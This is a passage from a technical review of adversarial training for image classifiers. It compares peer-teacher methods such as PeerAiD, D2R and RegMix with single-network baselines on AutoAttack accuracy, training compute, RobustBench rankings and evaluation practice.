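Jung and colleagues compared PeerAiD with seven other adversarial training methods, including CAT and several kinds of distillation. The table gives AutoAttack accuracies at ε = 8/255. The strongest competitor was either RSLAD or AKD2, which uses two fixed teachers, one ordinary and one robust.

| Dataset and student | Standard adversarial training | Best other method | PeerAiD | Gain over best other |
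|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 46.79% | 51.03% (RSLAD) | 52.57% | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 48.07% | 54.25% (AKD2) | 55.21% | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 21.84% | 25.96% (RSLAD) | 27.33% | 1.37 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 23.99% | 28.88% (AKD2) | 30.06% | 1.18 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 17.80% | 20.01% (AKD2) | 21.67% | 1.66 |
| TinyImageNet, WideResNet-34-10 | 20.57% | 24.09% (AKD2) | 24.82% | 0.73 |

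PeerAiD's gains are small but consistent, and PGD did not inflate them. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, its accuracy was lower than CAT's under 20-step PGD (29.69% against 31.44%) but higher under AutoAttack (27.33% against 25.93%), so a comparison based only on PGD would have wrongly ranked CAT higher.

PeerAiD also improved clean accuracy in some cases. On TinyImageNet with ResNet-18, the student scored 55.19%, compared with 50.47% for AKD2. But on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, it scored 2.2 points lower than AKD2.

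Some of the robustness came from weight averaging, which combines the network's parameters from different points in training. PeerAiD and AKD2 both used it. Without it, PeerAiD's AutoAttack accuracy on TinyImageNet fell from 21.67% to 20.00%, about the same as AKD2's 20.01%. But averaging alone doesn't explain PeerAiD's advantage, because the other methods reached at most 19.62% when Jung and colleagues added weight averaging to them.

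A larger peer did not help on CIFAR-100, where a ResNet-18 student had 26.99% AutoAttack accuracy with a WideResNet-34-10 peer, slightly less than with a ResNet-18 peer. With MobileNetV2, a small network often used in distillation, PeerAiD scored only 0.17 points higher than RSLAD on CIFAR-10.

The same tests independently check CAT. Under AutoAttack, CAT again beat TRADES, by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 points on CIFAR-100. On TinyImageNet, CAT scored 15.19%, close to the 15.63% in its own paper, but standard adversarial training scored 17.80%, compared with 13.78% in the *CAT* paper. CAT's apparent gain on that dataset therefore seems to depend on a weak baseline.

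### D2R: a guide that shapes the attack

D2R (Liu et al., 2025) also uses a peer's clean-image prediction to direct the attack. It trains a small guide network alongside a larger target network, which the defender keeps. The guide learns from clean images with correct labels. The target has no cross-entropy term of its own and learns about the labels only through the guide.

For an image x and its adversarial version x′, the loss is

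$$L = \lambda L_{CE}(g(x),y) + \|g(x)-t(x')\|^2 + \alpha D_{KL}\big(g(x)\,\|\,t(x')\big) + \beta\,\Big|D_{KL}\big(t(x)\,\|\,g(x)\big) - D_{KL}\big(g(x)\,\|\,t(x)\big)\Big|$$

where g and t are the outputs of the guide and the target. The second and third terms draw the target's adversarial output towards the guide's clean one. Using the squared difference alone would give nearly the same method as LBGAT, an earlier design with a learning guide.

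Liu and colleagues intend the last term to align the two networks' clean predictions, but it can be zero even when those predictions disagree. Suppose the guide gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the target gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is about 0.83 in both directions, so the difference is zero, although the networks choose different classes.

In the step called collaborative adversarial generation, the attack changes the image to increase the divergence between the target's prediction for the perturbed image and the guide's prediction for the clean one. Only the target processes the perturbed image, so the attack doesn't search for a perturbation that fools both networks. The attack is close to PeerAiD's with the two distributions in the divergence swapped.

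The ablations use a WideResNet-34-10 as the target on CIFAR-10, with attacks at ε = 0.031.

| Version of D2R | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0, β = 1 | 88.35% | 53.85% | 53.82% | 52.80% |
| α = 30, β = 1 | 85.87% | 56.50% | 55.62% | 53.87% |
| α = 30, β = 20 | 86.00% | 56.60% | 55.69% | 54.04% |
| α = 30, β = 20, with collaborative generation | 85.68% | 56.73% | 56.66% | 54.65% |

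Raising α from 0 to 30 added 1.07 points under AutoAttack but lowered clean accuracy by 2.48 points. Raising β from 1 to 20 added 0.17 points, which could be normal variation between training runs. Collaborative generation added 0.61 points. It made almost no difference under PGD but added nearly a point under the Carlini-Wagner attack, so PGD understated this gain.

On CIFAR-10, the complete method was 2.42 points more accurate than LBGAT under AutoAttack, but 2.54 points less accurate on clean images. Its gain under AutoAttack was only 0.28 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.19 points on TinyImageNet, where both methods used the same architecture and training settings. As in the MAT experiments, Liu and colleagues found that a guide that was still learning gave better robustness than a pretrained one of the same design, but both groups measured this with PGD.

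### RegMix: mutual learning inside one network

In *RegMix*, Liu and Ojha (2025) applied the losses of mutual learning to a single network. They started from FGSM-PGK, a fast single-network method that uses two perturbed versions of each image, an initial one from the starting perturbation and a final one from following the gradient. FGSM-PGK penalises the squared distance between the network's outputs for the two versions.

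RegMix replaces that penalty with a divergence in each direction:

$$\alpha\,D_{KL}\big(f(x_{final})\,\|\,f(x_{initial})\big) + \beta\,D_{KL}\big(f(x_{initial})\,\|\,f(x_{final})\big)$$

On CIFAR-10, α is 50 and β is 20. The unequal weights make one direction count more than the other, which isn't possible with a squared distance because it is symmetric. The full version adds a third divergence, between the final adversarial prediction and the clean one.

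With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the full version raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 55.31% to 56.83%, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 49.51% to 49.86%. Clean accuracy fell from 81.58% to 80.08%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.56 points and clean accuracy fell by 2.70 points.

Liu and Ojha also claim that their method improves resistance to perturbations larger than those used in training. With a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, the claim held under 50-step PGD (44.71% compared with 43.80%) but not under AutoAttack (34.59% compared with 34.81%).

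RegMix shows that mutual-learning losses can work without a second network, but Liu and Ojha did not compare it with a two-network version. The closest comparison is in the *CAT* paper, where one network trained with two kinds of attack gained 0.51 points under AutoAttack over standard adversarial training, and a pair of TRADES networks gained 1.09 points over a single TRADES network. The baselines differ, so this is only weak evidence that a second network helps.

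A separate peer may also help because its mistakes can differ from the network's own. When one network compares its predictions for two versions of an image, both come from the same parameters and can share the same mistake. After MAT's networks trained together, each still correctly classified some adversarial examples that fooled the other, so a peer can supply the correct answer on those images.

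## 2020 to 2026: comparison with single networks at equal cost

Peer teachers raised AutoAttack accuracy by at most about two and a half percentage points, and training two networks can take twice as much computation as training one. A defender could use the same computation for a larger network or more training images. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the main public leaderboard was trained that way, and some single-network methods also beat peer-taught networks of the same architecture.

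### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison shows that a second network caused a gain only if everything else is the same: the architecture, the training images, the rest of the loss, the amount of computation, the number of networks that run at test time and the strength of the attack. A difference in any of these can change the measured accuracy by as much as the gain. On TinyImageNet, for example, weight averaging raised PeerAiD's AutoAttack accuracy by about as much as PeerAiD's lead over the best other method.

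Extra training images have an especially large effect, so researchers often compare methods without them. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) call this a conventional fairness assumption.

MAT, CAT, PeerAiD and D2R each deploy one network, so it is fair to compare them with single networks of the same size. An ensemble of three networks runs all three on every input, so a fair comparison is with a single network that takes about three times as much computation to run.

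### The cost of one batch

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues measure training compute in forward passes. An ordinary update takes the compute of about three forward passes, one for the forward pass itself and two for the backward pass. An attack step takes about two, because it needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights.

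Standard adversarial training with ten PGD steps therefore takes 23 passes per batch, 20 to make the adversarial examples and three to update the weights. This involves 11 gradient computations, compared with one in training without adversarial examples. Two mutually trained networks need twice as many passes, plus a clean forward pass each to supply the target probabilities, for a total of 48. MAT's published algorithm also backpropagates through those clean predictions, which raises the total to 52.

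The table applies the same count to other methods, assuming ten attack steps and networks of equal size. The TRADES figure comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, and the others follow from each method's loss function.

| Training | Forward passes per batch | Networks at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 1 |
| Standard adversarial training | 23 | 1 |
| TRADES | 27 | 1 |
| D2R | 29 or fewer | 1 |
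| PeerAiD | 30 | 1 |
| MAT | 52 | 1 |
| CAT, standard and TRADES | 52 | 1 |
| CEAT, three sub-models | 78 | 3 |

PeerAiD needs little more computation than TRADES because it attacks only the student. Its peer adds four passes, one for the clean-image target and three for the peer's own update. D2R's guide adds the equivalent of at most three passes, and less in practice because it is smaller than the target network. A second network therefore doubles the computation in MAT and CAT, but not in PeerAiD or D2R. MAT and CAT produce two robust networks, though, so their computation per network is close to that of a single-network method if the defender can use both.

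A single network could train for twice as many updates with the compute MAT uses. On a fixed set of images, this would probably make the network less robust, because of robust overfitting. Bartoldson and colleagues find that when training uses high-quality generated images, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. Doubling the compute would then allow about 1.4 times as many parameters and 1.4 times as many images.

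Single-step attacks would reduce computation much more, since FGSM training needs only about five passes per batch, but they risk catastrophic overfitting. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) attributes this failure to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which let a network do well on the training attack without becoming robust.

### The RobustBench standings

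*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks published defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack where one is known. It also distributes many of the networks as software. In May 2026, the newest networks in that collection dated from 2024, so later methods may do better.

Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16 leads on CIFAR-10. (The first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width multiplier.) They trained it on the original images and 500 million generated ones, making adversarial examples with ten PGD steps on the network itself. They also used the TRADES loss, softened labels and weight averaging. The recipe follows *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which held the record before 2024 with one of its variants.

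Three other methods rank near the top. MeanSparse modifies a network after training, and MixedNUTS combines an accurate ordinary network with a robust one at test time. MIMIR, which leads on ImageNet, uses masked image modelling, in which a network learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. The table gives accuracies at ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and rank | Method | Architecture | Clean | AutoAttack |
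|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1st | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 2nd | MeanSparse | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 3rd | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| CIFAR-10, 5th | The 2023 recipe | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10, 6th | MixedNUTS | ResNet-152 and WideResNet-70-16 | 95.19% | 69.71% |
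| ImageNet, 1st | MIMIR | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4th | MixedNUTS | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L | 81.48% | 58.50% |

The top five CIFAR-10 entries all use or modify the 2023 recipe, which has no peer network; the fourth changes the architecture. MixedNUTS uses a second network, but to improve accuracy on clean images. Compared with the 2023 network of the same robust architecture, it is about two points more accurate on clean images and one point less accurate under attack.

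LBGAT, the method with a learning guide that D2R resembles, ranks only 60th and 65th among the 75 defended CIFAR-10 networks. On ImageNet, the top three entries each use a single Swin-L, a large transformer. The collection lists their architectures and papers but not their full training procedures, so they may have been trained with a peer. The ImageNet perturbation limit is also only 4/255, whereas the ensemble-trained networks of 2017 had almost no white-box accuracy at 16/255.

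### The same architecture without a peer

Leaderboard rank favours large networks and large datasets, so it is a poor measure of the peer's effect. For a closer comparison, the table gives AutoAttack accuracies for a single architecture, WideResNet-34-10. The PeerAiD figures are Jung and colleagues' own, and the others come from Croce and colleagues.

| Method | Second network in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
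|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation (2020) | No | 56.17% | 28.86% |
| An augmentation strategy (2022) | No | 57.81% | 31.85% |
| LBGAT | Yes | 52.86% | 31.20% |
| PeerAiD | Yes | 55.21% | 30.06% |

Adversarial weight perturbation trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights shift in a damaging direction. On CIFAR-10, without extra images, it scored about one point higher than PeerAiD and 1.5 points higher than D2R (54.65%), with nearly the same clean accuracy as D2R. On CIFAR-100, LBGAT and PeerAiD both scored higher than it did, and the augmentation method scored higher still. Peer training therefore seems more competitive when there are more classes and fewer images of each, but it doesn't have the best score on either dataset.

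These methods differ in training length, augmentation and compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the peer's effect. A peer mostly changes the training targets, so it could be combined with weight perturbation or better augmentation and could still improve the stronger single-network methods.

### Larger networks and generated images

Extra training data had a much larger effect than peer networks did. In late 2020, RobustBench listed two WideResNet-70-16 networks from the same paper. The one trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images scored 57.14%, and the one that also used extra images scored 65.87%.

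Generated images give a similar advantage. A ResNet-18 variant trained with 100 million of them reached 58.50%, compared with 52.57% for PeerAiD's ResNet-18. The best score for a WideResNet-70-16 trained on generated images rose from 66.10% in 2021 to 70.69% in 2023, partly because the images came from better diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The generators are also second networks, so an equal-compute comparison should include the computation needed to train and run them.

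Larger networks help more when they have more data. With the 2023 recipe, moving from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16, which has about seven times as many parameters, raised accuracy from 67.31% to 70.69%. LBGAT, which used no extra images, gained only 0.71 points when its network was enlarged from WideResNet-34-10 to WideResNet-34-20, which has about four times as many parameters.

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) likewise found that larger models did not bring proportionate gains in robustness. A badly chosen size can also waste computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter network on more images, using as much computation as the 267-million-parameter record holder of 2023, and their network scored 0.9 points higher. A fair single-network baseline therefore needs a well-chosen size as well as the same total computation.

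The relative benefit of more data and larger models depends on the test. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that ten times as much data lowered attack success by about 3.2% on average, while a model ten times as large lowered it by about 13.4%. Its tests used random perturbations, masks, image corruptions and style changes rather than gradient-based perturbations, so these figures don't predict accuracy under AutoAttack.

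### One larger network or an ensemble

Doubling the width of a WideResNet roughly quadruples its computation, so running one WideResNet-34-20 takes about as much computation as running four WideResNet-34-10 networks. In Croce and colleagues' tables, three methods with CIFAR-10 results for both sizes gained between 0.71 and 0.79 points from the larger one. An ensemble of four would need to beat a single member by more than that to be a better use of the computation.

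Without extra images, a larger single network improves only a little. Adding a fourth sub-model to the CEAT ensemble raised its AutoAttack accuracy by 1.41 points, so ensembles may be worthwhile in that setting. However, Li and colleagues used a different architecture, so their result doesn't establish how much four WideResNets would gain. With generated images, an ensemble must gain more to be worthwhile, because a larger single network also improves more.

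The collection contains only one CIFAR-10 ensemble of identical networks, three ResNet-50s that scored 51.56%. A separately published single ResNet-50 scored 49.25%, and a single WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES scored 53.08%. Because the training methods and amounts of computation differ, these results don't settle whether an ensemble outperforms a single network when both use the same amount of computation. They show that a single network of a better design can score higher than an ensemble of three.

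### Who may attack what

When a defender deploys a peer-taught network, a white-box attacker has that network's parameters. The peer's vulnerability to attacks on itself matters only if the defender deploys the peer too.

When the deployed network's parameters are secret, an attacker can use a leaked peer to compute transfer attacks. The peer may be a poor surrogate, though, because networks in Liao's experiments resisted their partner's examples much better than examples from holdout models. A defender who tests only with the peer's examples will therefore overestimate the network's resistance to other transfer attacks.

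A white-box attacker of an ensemble has access to every sub-model and attacks their combined output. An attack computed on one sub-model is only a transfer attack against the rest, and it can miss perturbations that exploit several sub-models at once. The same applies if a defender combines two mutually trained networks after training, so results for either network alone don't give the robustness of the pair.

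An attacker who knows the training method but not the parameters can train a surrogate the same way. Attacks from such surrogates roughly halved the transfer accuracy of DVERGE's eight-network ensemble. Anyone with similar data and enough computation can reproduce a published method, so evaluations of a defence that depends on secret parameters should include its accuracy against these surrogates as well as ordinary ones.

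### Tests for gradient masking

Croce and colleagues accept a defence only if its gradients are generally non-zero and it uses neither randomness nor an optimisation loop at test time. Defences that break these rules often rely on gradient masking. The rules exclude an ensemble that picks a sub-model at random for each input. They also exclude a strict majority vote, because a small change to the image usually leaves the votes unchanged, so the gradient is zero. A tester can avoid the zero gradient by attacking the average of the sub-models' probabilities, as Tramèr and colleagues did with EMPIR.

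Tests of peer-taught networks need an attack that uses the gaps between class scores, because PGD on cross-entropy can overstate the networks' accuracy, as it did with MAT. RobustBench's tutorial has a similar example with a single network, which kept 58% accuracy on 50 CIFAR-10 images under an ordinary PGD attack but only 52% under two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

Fifty images are enough for a demonstration but too few to rank defences. Even with the full 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point, and differences between training runs add further uncertainty. Gains below one point are common among peer methods and need repeated training runs to support them.

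Because AutoAttack can't adapt to a new defence, *RobustBench* also invites adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack's results suggest that it overestimated robustness. For a defence with several networks, an adaptive attack should target the combined output, try different losses and run until more steps and restarts no longer lower accuracy. Transfer attacks from the peer network and from surrogates trained the same way are another check, since neither should lower accuracy more than the white-box attack does.

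### Limits of adversarial training

Large single networks are still far from fully robust. Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 networks and fitted their adversarial loss to a formula:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Adding parameters shrinks the first term and adding images shrinks the second, but neither changes E. Better generated images lower both B and E. The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% even with unlimited images as good as real ones.

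To find out why, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 adversarial images that had fooled the best network. They judged 727 invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or the image look like another class. If people would also correctly classify every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

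The study is small, but it suggests that a perturbation budget of 8/255 doesn't always preserve an image's correct label. Invalid images account for about 7 of the 26 percentage points that the best network loses, so most of its errors are real failures. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best network.

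Adversarial training also tends to lower clean accuracy. In experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues identified training images that the network classified correctly but could be made to misclassify with less than a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly affected robustness, and using a moderate perturbation on them improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robustness. It therefore seems possible to avoid some of the loss in clean accuracy without a second network.

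Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric reason for the remaining failures. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to one class with at least 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and changing the pixels until the network reached that confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 directions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for natural photographs of a class. If a set extends in almost every direction, nearly any image lies close to it, so a small perturbation can move the image into the set.

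The measured dimension depends partly on the random starting points, but those points also show how easily a network can become confident about meaningless noise. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where the dimension was lower, though even the most robust networks had a dimension far above that of natural images. The correlation doesn't prove that reducing the dimension would make a network robust. If it would, a peer could help by making the network confident about fewer meaningless images, but a peer with the same false confidence would help little.
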